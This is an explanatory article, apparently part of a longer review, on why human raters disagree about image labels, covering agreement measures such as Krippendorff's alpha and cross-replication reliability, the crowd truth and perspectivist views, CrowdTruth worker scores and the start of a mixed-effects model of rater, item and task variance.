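# Why human raters disagree on image labels: rater locale, label identity and task framing as sources of variance

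## How images are labelled and how disagreement is measured

Image labelling means recording which words apply to which pictures. Developers of image classifiers, the programs that name what a photograph contains, need very large numbers of these records to train a classifier and to check its output. The records usually come from raters (also called annotators or crowd workers), who look at a picture and answer a short question about it. They judge image-label pairs, each made up of one image and one word, such as "bird", that may or may not apply to it.

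Raters who judge the same pair of image and label often give different answers. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023) point out that labelling projects nevertheless typically assume each pair has one correct answer. They trace the ambiguity to three sources: the raters' backgrounds, the way an image depicts the word, and the definition of the task. Measuring how much each source contributes requires some knowledge of how labels are produced, and a measure of agreement that remains valid when the raters, the words or the question change.

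### From photograph to label

*The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) documents each step in how a team at Google built Open Images V4, a public dataset of 9.2 million photographs. The team began in November 2015 with Flickr photographs whose licence allowed reuse, then removed near-duplicates and any image that appeared elsewhere on the internet. The vocabulary held 19,794 words, too many for a person to check against every photograph, so existing classifiers proposed candidates. For the test images, the team kept every word that a classifier proposed with a confidence above 0.5. For the training images, they sampled candidates from the whole range of scores, so raters also saw words that the classifiers had rated as unlikely.

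A rater then saw one photograph with one candidate word and judged whether the thing it named was present. Confirmed words became positive labels, rejected words became negative labels, and unchecked words stayed unknown. Because raters never chose the word, someone who would have called a picture "illustration" or "robin" had to decide whether "bird" was acceptable.

Image-label pairs checked by crowdsourcing went to seven untrained workers, and the majority answer became the label. Pairs checked inside Google went to three trained raters if the word was difficult, such as "ginger beer", and to one if it was easy. The internal raters supplied about four fifths of the checked labels on the training images, so a good part of the dataset probably has only one judgement per pair, which makes disagreement impossible to detect there.

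Parrish and colleagues drew on the same photographs but gave raters a third option, so the choices for the word "bird" were "Bird", "Not Bird" and "Unable to tell". Raters spent an average of 5.6 seconds on each image-word pair and could not go back to change an answer. Parrish and colleagues then combined the answers into one label by supermajority vote. A pair was a "clear yes" if at least 66% of raters said the word applied, a "clear no" if at least 66% said it did not, and "ambiguous" otherwise.

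The choice of rule can change an image's label. Suppose seven raters judge a pair, and four choose "Bird" while three choose "Not Bird". A simple majority labels the image a bird. The 66% rule labels it ambiguous, because four of seven is only 57% and the rule requires five votes. The ambiguous category includes both pairs on which confident raters contradict each other and pairs on which most raters agree that they cannot tell.

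Unanimity is an even stricter rule. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) adopted it in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* for a contest in which classifiers had to tell birds from bicycles. They wanted only images that nobody could dispute and discarded the rest.

A majority vote discards information about how many raters disagreed, since seven votes to none and four to three both produce the label "bird". Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, argue that majority labels are a poor basis for scoring a classifier when the question has no objective answer, or when an error on an obvious case does more harm than an error on a borderline one. They recommend scoring the classifier against each rater separately and averaging the scores.

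### A drawing of a bird

Raters who look carefully at the same image can still label it differently because they disagree about what a word covers. If the image is a pencil drawing of a robin and the candidate word is "bird", some raters will accept the word because the drawing shows a bird, while others will reject it because no actual bird is present.

Such habits can vary with rater locale, the country or region where a rater works. When Kuznetsova and colleagues asked raters to draw boxes around objects, raters in some parts of the world included the whole arm in the box for a "human hand". The team dealt with this by showing worked examples before every session.

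The disagreement also depends on the pair of image and label. It mostly goes away if a sharp photograph of a robin replaces the drawing, and it also goes away if the drawing stays but the word changes to "illustration". Label identity, meaning which word the rater has to judge, is therefore a source of variation separate from the picture. Drawings and other depictions are not rare. Kuznetsova and colleagues had raters mark boxes that contained a cartoon, drawing, statue or other depiction, and 5.45% of the boxes in the training images were marked.

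Task framing covers the wording of the question, the answer options, the instructions and any suggested answer on the screen. The instructions for the bird-or-bicycle contest show how framing can change a rater's answer even when their view of the picture stays the same. The opening question was whether the photo contained a bird or a depiction of one, with toys, paintings and cartoons given as examples. A rater looking at the robin should answer yes. A later item in the same form was the statement that the picture shows a real, live bird and not a painting, drawing or sculpture, and here the same rater should answer "false". To choose "Definitely yes", a rater also had to be confident that no other rater would guess "no", so Brown and colleagues were in effect collecting predictions about other people as well as judgements about pictures.

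The effects of the rater, the image-label pair and the task are harder to separate in data than in theory, because a difference between raters can depend on something the instructions leave out. Adding one sentence to say that drawings count would probably remove most of the disagreement about the robin without changing anyone's idea of a bird.

A rater who believes that drawings count may still press "Not Bird" by mistake, which is easy at one pair every few seconds. The recorded answer is the same as that of a rater who rejected the label deliberately. Resnick and colleagues use the term "label noise" for a mismatch between the answer a rater records and the judgement the rater holds. They list inattention, fatigue, lack of expertise, poor task design and ambiguous instructions among its causes.

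Asking the same person again later is one way to separate them. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes combining a measure of agreement between raters with a measure of each rater's agreement with their own earlier answers. If raters contradict each other but each stays consistent, the likely explanation is a difference in perspective. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult. If raters agree with each other but are individually inconsistent, that suggests systematic error. However, a rater who wavers over the robin because it is a borderline case will look much like one who was tired, and a rater who misread the instructions both times will look like one with a firm opinion.

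### Krippendorff's alpha

The obvious measure of agreement, the percentage of answers that match, includes matches that happen by chance. Two raters who each press "Bird" nine times out of ten without looking at the screen will agree on 82% of images. Matches also become harder to get as the number of answer options grows, so percentages from different tasks are not comparable (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007, *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*).

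Their preferred alternative is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement with a correction for chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as one minus a ratio:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the share of mismatches among pairs of answers to the same image. Expected disagreement is the share of mismatches among pairs of answers drawn from the whole table, regardless of image. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when answers to the same image match no more often than answers to different images, and negative when they match less often.

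An invented table of three raters and four images, all with the word "bird", is enough for the arithmetic.

| Image | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a heron | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Drawing of a robin | yes | no | yes | 1 of 3 |
| Distant kite | no | yes | no | 1 of 3 |
| Photograph of a bicycle | no | no | no | 3 of 3 |

Three answers to one image form three pairs, so the table has 12 within-image pairs. Four of these pairs do not match, so observed disagreement is 4/12, or 0.33. Expected disagreement is based on all pairs of answers in the table, regardless of image. The six "yes" and six "no" answers form 66 possible pairs, of which 6 × 6 = 36 join a "yes" to a "no", so expected disagreement is 36/66, or 0.55. Alpha is therefore 1 − (4/12)/(36/66), or 0.39. The raters match on two-thirds of within-image pairs, which is well above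 chance here but far from perfect agreement.

Now a photograph of a pigeon replaces the bicycle, and all three raters say "yes". A toy duck replaces the kite, and two raters say "yes" and one says "no". Eight of the 12 within-image pairs still match, so raw agreement is unchanged. But the table now has ten "yes" answers and two "no" answers, so only 10 × 2 = 20 of the 66 possible pairs would mismatch. Expected disagreement drops to 0.30, below the observed 0.33, and alpha falls to −0.10.

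The effect also occurs in larger tables. If two raters judge 100 images and agree on 90, alpha is 0.80 when they agree on 45 "yes" and 45 "no" answers, but 0.24 when they agree on 88 "yes" and two "no" answers. Alpha is lower in the second case because the raters seldom agree on the rare answer. At least one of them said "no" on 12 images, but both did on only two.

Statisticians have argued for decades over whether this is a defect. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) reviews the complaints, known as the kappa paradox after Cohen's kappa, an older coefficient for two raters that behaves the same way. Some critics have proposed coefficients that are less sensitive to skew, and one pair wanted to drop kappa altogether. Defenders reply that alpha measures whether the answers distinguish between images. Raters who say "yes" to nearly every image have given little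 evidence that they can distinguish between them, even if every answer is right. That interpretation seems sound, but it means that two labels with equally careful raters can differ widely in alpha merely because one of them nearly always applies.

Alpha also suits crowd work because it takes any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings, which matters when each rater sees only part of the collection. An image with only one answer is excluded because there is no other answer to compare it with. Analysts do have to decide how to treat "Unable to tell". The version for unordered categories counts any two different answers as a full mismatch, so "Bird" against "Unable to tell" weighs as much as "Bird" against "Not Bird". An analyst who places "Unable to tell" midway between the other two can use a version that penalises smaller differences less. On the same set of example ratings, Krippendorff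 obtains 0.743 with unordered categories, 0.815 with ranks and 0.849 with evenly spaced values.

### Comparing two groups of raters

Alpha describes agreement within one pool of raters. To find out whether raters in two countries differ, an analyst needs a figure for agreement between pools. Wong and colleagues devised one, cross-replication reliability, for a project in which raters in three cities judged the same facial expressions. Its form is familiar:

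κₓ = 1 − (observed cross-group disagreement ÷ expected cross-group disagreement)

Here each pair contains one answer from each group. Observed disagreement is the share of same-image pairs in which the answers differ. Expected disagreement is the share that differ among all possible pairs, regardless of image.

A low value has two possible causes. The groups may see the images differently, or each group may be so divided internally that two people picked at random would clash wherever they came from. The normalised form corrects for internal division:

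normalised κₓ = κₓ ÷ √(reliability within group A × reliability within group B)

Wong and colleagues modelled the normalised value on a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 for correlations between imperfectly measured quantities. The value is 1 if a second group perfectly reproduces the first group's pattern of answers, including the disagreements within it.

The invented answers below show why the correction matters. Each group has two raters, who judge the same six images. Raters within each group disagree in the left half of the table and agree in the right half.

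| Image | Divided: group A | Divided: group B | United: group A | United: group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 2 | yes, yes | yes, no | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 3 | yes, no | yes, yes | yes, yes | no, no |
| 4 | no, no | no, no | no, no | no, no |
| 5 | no, no | no, yes | no, no | no, no |
| 6 | no, yes | no, no | no, no | yes, yes |

For the divided groups, each image yields four cross-group pairs, 24 in all. Eight of these mismatch, two each on images 2, 3, 5 and 6, so observed disagreement is 0.33. Every rater says "yes" to half the images, so expected disagreement is 0.50, and κₓ is 1 − 0.33/0.50 = 0.33. The two raters within group A also mismatch on two of the six images, as do the two within group B, and the same arithmetic gives each group an internal reliability of 0.33. The normalised value is therefore 0.33 ÷ √(0.33 × 0.33) = 1. Raters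 disagree across groups exactly as often as within them, so the low κₓ alone would overstate the division between the groups.

The united groups also produce eight mismatches in 24 pairs, four each on images 3 and 6, and κₓ is again 0.33. Both internal reliabilities are now 1, so the normalised value stays at 0.33, and group membership explains all of the disagreement. An analyst could not tell the two situations apart from κₓ alone.

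The internal figures here come from a many-rater version of Cohen's kappa, as in Wong and colleagues' analysis. Because the table is so small, using alpha instead would raise the figure for the divided groups from 0.33 to 0.39 and make the normalised value 0.86. The two measures converge as the number of answers grows.

The choice of kappa is contentious for a different reason. Kappa uses each side's own rate of "yes" answers as its baseline. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a fault because part of a systematic difference between raters is then not counted as disagreement. Wong and colleagues want this property because they are comparing populations that may well say "yes" at different rates. The objection has some force for research on rater locale, since a reader would want to know if one country's raters generally apply a word more readily than raters in other countries. It is safer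 to report the rates of "yes" alongside kappa.

Normalised values are also unstable when the internal reliabilities are small. If each group's internal reliability is 0.05, a κₓ of 0.04 normalises to 0.8 and a κₓ of 0.02 to 0.4, though a handful of answers could account for the difference. Wong and colleagues left the large-sample behaviour of both measures to future work.

### The dispute over thresholds

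Researchers commonly want a threshold for acceptable agreement. The best known, 0.6, comes from a 1977 scale by Landis and Koch that labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Many journals and projects use 0.6 as a minimum. Computational linguists have been stricter. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, describe a widespread belief in that field that 0.8 guarantees usable data and that anything under 0.67 is suspect.

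Wong and colleagues consider it unreasonable to apply a fixed reliability threshold to crowd data. They say older annotation work typically involved two graduate students with detailed guidelines and a balanced set of items. Crowd workers vary far more in culture and training, and their tasks are often open to interpretation. Published reliabilities for judging whether online comments are toxic, for example, range from 0.2 to 0.4. Crowd datasets are also often skewed, and skew alone can determine whether the data meets the threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, the two raters who matched on 90 of 100 images pass when the labels are balanced (0.80) but fail when they are skewed (0.24).

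Meeting the reliability threshold does not guarantee much either. Reidsma and Carletta show that machine learning can tolerate low reliability as long as the disagreement looks like random noise. Patterned disagreement is worse because a model learns the pattern, and its measured performance then overstates its real performance. By that argument, random errors that lower alpha to 0.5 may do less damage than the disagreement left at an alpha of 0.8, if all of it comes from how raters in one country interpret one word. Resnick and colleagues warn of a related problem in testing. If raters' labels are right 90% of the time, a perfect classifier scores 90% against them, but so can a classifier that is right only 80% of the time if it repeats the raters' mistakes.

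Low agreement can still be a problem. Hayes and Krippendorff argue that beating chance is irrelevant and that the remaining unreliability must be tolerable for the intended use. In their worked example, five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles and reached an alpha of 0.76. They estimated about a 1% probability that the true alpha was below 0.70 and about a 95% probability that it was below 0.80. The ratings are therefore probably reliable enough for a use that requires an alpha of 0.70, but not for one that requires 0.80.

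Wong and colleagues propose comparing the crowd with trusted raters instead of applying a fixed agreement threshold. The trusted raters relabel a random sample of the project's data. If the crowd agrees far more than the trusted raters do, that may indicate collusion or guidelines that oversimplify the question. If it agrees far less, the guidelines may be vague, or the crowd may just be more varied. This seems better than a universal threshold of 0.6, but the project then has the difficulty of choosing whom to trust. If the trusted raters for "Thanksgiving" all live in the United States, the American understanding of the word becomes the standard, and raters elsewhere who don't share it will score as unreliable.

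A single coefficient for a whole dataset can also hide variation that comes from difficult items, complex labels or differences among the annotators, as Artstein explains in a chapter on agreement between annotators. For example, an overall alpha of 0.5 could reflect near-perfect agreement on "pizza" and almost none on "coach". Artstein recommends using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data as well as to accept or reject a labelling scheme. In practice, this means calculating agreement separately for each word, each group of raters and each version of the task.

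## The crowd truth theory: disagreement as information

Krippendorff's alpha and similar coefficients count every mismatch between raters as a loss of reliability. In *Harnessing Disagreement in Crowdsourcing a Relation Extraction Gold Standard*, Aroyo and Welty (2013) proposed that much of this disagreement is information about the material being labeled. They argued that a dataset should record the spread of many people's answers instead of a single correct answer, an idea they came to call crowd truth. Aroyo later co-wrote the bird study with Parrish and Laszlo.

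Their evidence came from text. Crowd workers read sentences from Wikipedia's medical articles, each with two highlighted terms, and ticked every relation they thought the sentence expressed between the terms. The final list had twelve relations, such as "treats", "causes" and "side effect", plus "none" and "other".

### From interpretation to lost information

Crowd truth theory treats labelling as interpretation, because a rater has to decide what a sentence or picture means before choosing a label. One item often has several reasonable interpretations, according to Aroyo and Welty. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) gives the example of a sentence linking gadolinium agents to the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis in patients with kidney failure. Some workers chose "causes" and others "side effect". Both answers fit, and most experts could not tell from the sentence which was right.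 On this view, forcing raters to agree destroys information about an item's reasonable interpretations.

The conclusion also depends on disagreement coming mostly from the material, not from careless workers. Aroyo and Welty illustrate this with two sentences about typhus. Every worker chose "treats" for the sentence describing antibiotics as the first-line treatment. Workers split over the other sentence because it only implies that antibiotics treat typhus. It describes the wartime use of DDT against the insects that spread the disease, at a time when antibiotics were scarce.

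Two sentences can illustrate the theory but not test it. The 2013 experiment offers broader evidence. Aroyo and Welty report that two expert judges reviewed the crowd's answers and found that 81% of the time, a relation chosen by at least one worker was a reasonable reading, so most of the variety, though not all of it, was worth keeping.

### The seven myths

The 2015 article lists seven "myths" behind ordinary labelling practice: that each example has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad, that detailed guidelines help, that one rater per example is enough, that experts label better, that all examples are equal, and that labels stay valid forever.

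Aroyo and Welty dispute the belief that disagreement is bad, arguing that it can reveal an ambiguous sentence, a vague relation or a worker who is doing a poor job. Treating all disagreement as poor quality makes it impossible to tell these causes apart. Aroyo and Welty also suggest giving ambiguous examples less weight when training and testing software, since people have trouble with them too.

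Aroyo and Welty object that detailed guidelines often raise agreement by dictating the answer. One project told its annotators to treat geographic relations as static. Under that rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming "here" to escape the chaos in the capital counted as placing her in the capital, although one clear reading is that she is somewhere else. They call this "perfuming" the agreement scores. Guidelines are also slow to write. Aroyo and Welty's own earlier task for experts took eight months to set up and needed ten pages of instructions for five relations before chance-corrected agreement passed 0.60.

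Aroyo and Welty found in pilot runs, however, that some instructions do help. Lay workers understood "diagnoses" differently from medical experts, who apply it to a drug or test that confirms a disease. Once the workers saw a short definition and an example of each relation, their answers matched the experts'. This is consistent with the theory, because Aroyo and Welty wanted disagreement to come from vague language and not from misunderstanding the task. But it limits their objection to guidelines that impose an answer where the material is ambiguous. A rule that drawings count as birds could clarify the task or impose an answer, depending on what the dataset is for.

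The belief that one rater is enough has the most practical consequences. Aroyo and Welty say that projects often show more than 90% of their examples to a single annotator, yet some sentences had five or six popular readings. To find out how many workers they needed, they gave the same 30 sentences to 10, 20 and 30 workers each. The distribution of answers looked the same with 20 and 30 workers but different with 10. In further runs, it became stable at 15 workers and stayed the same up to 50. They thought the number needed probably depended on the material, but did not investigate further.

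That comparison pooled 450 judgements, from 15 workers on each of 30 sentences. The distribution for a single picture with 15 raters is much less certain. If nine of them choose "Bird", the usual 95% margin of error is about 25 percentage points, so the share in the wider population of raters could be from 35% to 85%. Fifteen raters are enough to show that people disagree about a picture, but too few to show how evenly they divide.

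The crowd's higher average accuracy is weak evidence against experts because it depends on one very general relation, "associated with". Across all twelve relations, the crowd averaged 0.81 and the experts 0.79, but on "associated with" the crowd scored 0.87 and the experts 0.31. Without that relation, the experts average 0.84 and the crowd 0.80. The experts' most popular answer was also right every time, while the crowd's was right 74% of the time. Aroyo and Welty's explanation is that experts tend to settle on one strict interpretation and miss other reasonable ones. On these figures, experts are the better source for a single best answer and a crowd is better for the range of possible answers.

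### Whether truth is relative

Aroyo and Welty conclude more broadly that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative" and is closest to whatever people agree on. Their own experiments count against this. In one sentence, twelve of fifteen workers marked a "causes" relation between pneumonia and *Streptococcus*. The sentence does describe *Streptococcus* as a cause of pneumonia, but the highlighted "pneumonia" was an earlier occurrence of the word, in a clause about a different bacterium. The judges marked the crowd's answer wrong, though Aroyo and Welty concede that it is arguably reasonable. If consensus made an answer true, twelve votes out of fifteen should have made this one correct. Removing spammers and separating reasonable readings from unreasonable ones also make sense only if some answers are wrong however many people give them.

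The evidence supports the narrower claim that some items have more than one reasonable interpretation, while others have only one. This is enough to justify collecting many answers and keeping them. It also fits pictures better than the relativist claim does. A distant speck in the sky is either a bird or a paper kite, even if no rater can tell which, so raters split on it because they lack information. When they split on the drawing of a robin, they disagree about what the word "bird" covers.

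### The triangle of disagreement

Aroyo and Welty borrowed the triangle of reference from Ogden and Richards's *The Meaning of Meaning* (1923) to explain where disagreement comes from. Its corners are a sign, the thing it refers to (the referent), and the person who interprets it. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) uses a crowdsourcing version whose corners are a media unit, an annotation and a worker. For image labelling, these are the picture, the word and the rater.

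A problem with the image, the label or the rater can look like a problem with the other two. A blurred photograph makes careful raters disagree, so they look unreliable, and it can make a clear label such as "bird" look vague. A label with two meanings, such as "coach", can divide raters even when the photograph is sharp. A rater who clicks at random makes clear photographs look ambiguous. A project that scores only its raters will therefore mistake unclear images and labels for poor work by the raters.

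In *The Three Sides of CrowdTruth*, Aroyo and Welty (2014) examine how scores for detecting spammers depend on the quality of the sentences and of the "target semantics", the set of relations that workers choose from. They report that accounting for both significantly improves the worker scores. Their three sides are thus workers, sentences and relations, with no separate side for task design.

Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo later divided the sources differently, into rater, image-label pair and task set-up, and applied this division to 10,668 image-label pairs.

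| What varies | Corner of the triangle | Later division |
|---|---|---|
| The person answering | Worker | Rater |
| The picture | Media unit | Image-label pair |
| The word | Annotation | Image-label pair |
| The question, options and instructions | None | Task set-up |

The later division merges the picture and the word, which loses some detail but suits a task in which raters judge the two together. It also makes the task a separate category. This is useful because a time limit or a suggested answer on the screen can change what raters choose without changing what any word means, so neither fits in the triangle's annotation corner. Instructions could fit there, since a rule that drawings count changes what "bird" means in the task.

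The crowd truth researchers knew that tasks matter. In *CrowdTruth*, Inel, Khamkham and colleagues (2014) mention measuring the quality of workers, units and tasks. In *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) compared four tasks and found that the best cut-off for accepting an answer ranged from 0.05 to 0.6. They took this as support for the triangle, but the tasks also used different material and answers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the question. A reviewer of an earlier draft by Dumitrache and colleagues found the passage on how task ambiguity spreads through the triangle hard to follow.

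### The CrowdTruth scores

Dumitrache and colleagues turned the triangle into scores from 0 (low quality) to 1 (high quality). They represent each rater's answer as a list of zeros and ones, one for each option. If the options are "Bird", "Not Bird" and "Unable to tell", then "Bird" is (1, 0, 0) and "Not Bird" is (0, 1, 0). They measure the similarity between two lists by their cosine, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have no option in common.

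Four of the five main scores are weighted averages, and the fifth, worker quality, is the product of two of them. In the formulas, *i* and *j* are two different raters, *u* is an item, and *a* is an answer:

Unit quality: UQS(u) = Σ sim(i, j) × WQS(i) × WQS(j) ÷ Σ WQS(i) × WQS(j)

Worker-worker agreement: WWA(i) = Σ sim(i, j) × WQS(j) × UQS(u) ÷ Σ WQS(j) × UQS(u)

Worker-unit agreement: WUA(i) = Σ sim(i, all other raters combined) × UQS(u) ÷ Σ UQS(u)

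Worker quality: WQS(i) = WWA(i) × WUA(i)

Annotation quality: AQS(a) = Σ P(i chooses a, given that j did) × WQS(i) × WQS(j) ÷ Σ WQS(i) × WQS(j)

The similarities also weight answers by annotation quality, and the probability in the last formula weights items by unit quality. Each score therefore depends on the others. For example, an item's quality depends on how good its raters are, and a rater's quality depends on how clear the items were. The calculation starts with every score at 1 and repeats until the scores stop changing much. This is meant to keep ambiguous items from lowering raters' scores and bad raters from lowering items' scores.

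Suppose five raters judge the drawing of a robin, and three choose "Bird" while two choose "Not Bird". On the first pass all the weights are 1. Of the ten possible pairs of raters, four match, so unit quality is 0.40. The other scores differ between the two camps:

| First-pass score | "Bird" (three raters) | "Not Bird" (two raters) |
|---|---|---|
| Worker-worker agreement | 2 of 4 = 0.50 | 1 of 4 = 0.25 |
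| Worker-unit agreement | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Worker quality | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Annotation quality | 0.50 | 0.25 |

For a "Bird" rater, the other four answers combine to (2, 2, 0), and the cosine with (1, 0, 0) is 2 ÷ √8 = 0.71. For a "Not Bird" rater, the others combine to (3, 1, 0), and the cosine with (0, 1, 0) is 1 ÷ √10 = 0.32. Annotation quality here leaves out pairs in which rater *j* did not choose the answer, because the probability is undefined for them.

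The final score, the media unit-annotation score, measures how clearly the item shows a given answer. It is the share of raters who chose that answer, weighted by worker quality. With equal weights, "Bird" would score three out of five, or 0.60. With the first-pass worker scores, it gets (3 × 0.35) ÷ (3 × 0.35 + 2 × 0.08), or about 0.87. A second pass raises it to 0.98. The repeated passes turn a three-to-two split into near-certainty instead of preserving the disagreement.

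A single picture is an extreme case, because the formulas have no other evidence about the raters. Suppose the same five people judge ten pictures: eight clear photographs, four of them showing birds, on which everyone agrees, and two drawings on which they split three to two as before. "Bird" then scores 0.63 on each drawing after the first pass and 0.62 after the second, close to the raw share of 0.60. The two dissenters score well because they agree with the others on the photographs, and the drawings count for less because they have low unit quality. How well the method preserves a minority view therefore depends on how many contested pictures are in the batch.

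### Dissenters and spammers

Crowd truth filters out spammers by measuring how much each worker agrees with the others. This can penalize a coherent minority, a group of raters who share an interpretation that most others reject. In a batch made up entirely of contested drawings, a rater who tossed a coin would agree with half of the others on average. Each dissenter would agree with fewer than half, and so would get a lower worker score than the coin-tosser.

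Aroyo and Welty anticipated part of this problem. In the 2015 version of the method, they removed the least clear sentences before calculating worker scores. They labelled workers low quality only if they consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other worker. Inel and colleagues described "communities of thought" that differ from the majority but agree among themselves. In the four-task comparison, Dumitrache and colleagues said they aimed to find outliers in constant disagreement, not to punish minority views, and they checked samples by hand.

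Worker-worker agreement is an average over everyone, so it cannot distinguish a rater who agrees strongly with a few people from one who agrees weakly with many. The working rule in the four-task comparison was to mark workers as spammers when their agreement scores fell outside the standard deviation for the task. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one worker in six would score more than one standard deviation below average on any single measure.

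Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested CrowdTruth's worker score on two datasets that still included known spammers. In one, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and the dataset's creators had identified 19 of the raters as spammers. In the other, 207 crowd workers answered 16 survey questions, and 40 were spammers. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the workers by several methods and removed the lowest-scoring ones. Removing workers by their CrowdTruth scores reduced the variety of answers more than the other methods did, and on the harmful-language data it quickly became less accurate than removing nobody.

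The reason is that most real spammers gave answers that looked like anyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of clicking at random. Someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with many people and so gets a good worker score, while an honest dissenter does not. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters based on their answers alone, and using other evidence, such as time spent on the task or test questions with known answers.

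These results conflict with those of the crowd truth researchers Aroyo and Welty, who reported 99% accuracy for spam detection in 2013 and more than 90% in 2015. The 2025 results and the earlier figures may both be right for their own material, since medical sentences have more clear cases than questions of opinion do. The 2025 test used only two datasets, both of text, and its spammer labels came from earlier quality checks that could be mistaken. Still, its results match the arithmetic above, and researchers studying whether raters in different countries disagree should be wary of removing people for disagreeing.

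### From medical sentences to pictures

Aroyo and Welty say that their ideas apply to images, audio and video as well as text. They adapt the scores by replacing the sentences with the new material and then defining a fairly small set of possible answers. Inel and colleagues did this for pictures from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam, asking workers to draw a box around each flower and name it. This shows the software can handle pictures, but they did not report how accurate the labels were.

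The four-task comparison covered medical sentences, tweets, news sentences and sounds, but no pictures. Dumitrache and colleagues found that quality levelled off at about eight workers for the medical sentences, five for the tweets and ten for the news. It was still rising at ten for the sounds, a task in which one worker heard a balloon popping where another heard a gunshot. The figure of 15 to 20 workers is therefore not a general rule, and a project labelling pictures would have to find out how many workers it needs.

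Crowd truth also beat majority voting in all four tasks. On F1, which penalizes both missed and false labels, it scored 0.91 against 0.85 for the medical sentences and 0.96 against 0.93 for the tweets. The gap was much larger, at 0.96 against 0.54, for the news task, where workers could highlight any words. The smaller gaps are the better guide to image labeling, because checking whether a word fits an image offers only a few fixed options, as the medical and tweet tasks did.

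Reviewers questioned even those gains. One reviewer of the article by Dumitrache and colleagues thought majority voting was an unfair baseline because workers could give several answers, and objected that the best cut-off was known only after comparison with trusted labels. The reviewer also asked how the method would perform on tasks with only one right answer. Gerhard Wohlgenannt, who reviewed an earlier draft by Dumitrache and colleagues, expected that accepting any answer chosen by 30% of workers would give similar results. Reviewers also criticised the trusted labels because one of the article's authors had decided the cases on which crowd and experts disagreed.

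Dumitrache and colleagues defend the relabelling by arguing that expert labels contain errors and omissions. They also repeated the comparison using only the experts' labels for the three tasks that had them. Crowd truth still outperformed majority voting on news and sounds, but the two methods did essentially equally well on the medical sentences. They regard the cut-off as a trade-off between false labels and missed ones, and eventually want to drop it and record ambiguity on a continuous scale. That goal seems sound for images too, but a plain count of the answers would work almost as well as the weighted scores.

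The sentence experiments also reveal little about rater locale. Aroyo and Welty considered it critical that workers be fluent or native English speakers, and the crowdsourcing platform let them select workers by country. Their results show that people disagree about meaning, but not whether the disagreement varies by country or region.

### Perspectivism

The view that datasets should preserve different people's judgements is now called perspectivism. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile distinguish a weak form from a strong one in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2023). Under weak perspectivism, a project collects many answers to each item but may still reduce them to one label, for example by a weighted vote. Under strong perspectivism, it keeps all the answers when training or testing a classifier.

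Neither form requires truth to be relative. Cabitza and colleagues argue that raters may differ without any of them being wrong, but they also expect some answers to be errors. They object to majority labels partly because these can be a composite that doesn't fully match any one rater's judgement. In one study of 427 medical images, 13 radiologists reached an alpha of 0.76, yet none of them agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the cases.

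They also suggest a remedy for the way crowd truth treats minorities. A project can look for the "largest coherent minorities", groups of raters who agree with each other on particular parts of the dataset, and find the majority opinion within each group. For the robin, the project would check whether the people who choose "Not Bird" also reject drawings of cats and cars. If they do, they probably have a consistent view about drawings, which averaging over all raters would hide.

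Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that strong perspectivism has drawbacks. It requires more raters, many standard training methods cannot use several labels for one item, and testing is harder without a single correct answer. They recommend using at least 12 raters for a question with two possible answers, and recruiting people of more varied origin, culture and expertise. They leave open whether subjectivity can always be separated from error, and how to do it.

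## How a mixed-effects model divides the variance in labels

Mixed-effects models measure how much of the variation in a set of labels comes from raters, pictures and words, whereas CrowdTruth scores only grade these individually. The models are regressions that estimate the effects of chosen factors, such as rater locale, while giving each rater and each image-label pair its own baseline. Parrish and colleagues used one to compare the effects of locale, label and task.

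### From a table of answers to an equation

The analysis starts from a table with one row for each judgement, as in this invented extract:

| Rater | Locale | Image | Word | Task | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | United States | 101 | bird | direct question | 1 |
| R1 | United States | 102 | athlete | direct question | 1 |
| R2 | India | 101 | bird | direct question | 0 |
| R2 | India | 102 | athlete | direct question | 1 |
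| R3 | India | 101 | bird | check a suggested answer | 1 |

Each image-label pair is an item. The answer is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" or "unsure", which is how Parrish and colleagues coded their data. This simplifies the model, but a rater who rejects the label "bird" and a rater who cannot tell then count as agreeing.

The rows are not independent. All of R1's answers reflect R1's habits, and all the answers about image 101 reflect how clear that picture is. Statisticians call such data crossed, because each rater judges many items and many raters judge each item. School data are different, since each pupil belongs to one class and each class to one school. In *Who and What?*, a study of how people rate harmful language, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) point out that most analyses of variation between annotators ignore the crossed structure.

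The simplest model for crossed data has three terms:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + rᵢ + vⱼ

Here p is the probability that rater i says "yes" to item j. The left side is the log-odds of a "yes", which is 0 when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below. β₀ is the overall tendency to say "yes", rᵢ is the rater's departure from it and vⱼ is the item's. If β₀ is 0, a fairly generous rater (rᵢ = 0.5) who judges a fairly clear item (vⱼ = 1.4) has log-odds of 1.9, or an 87% chance of saying "yes".

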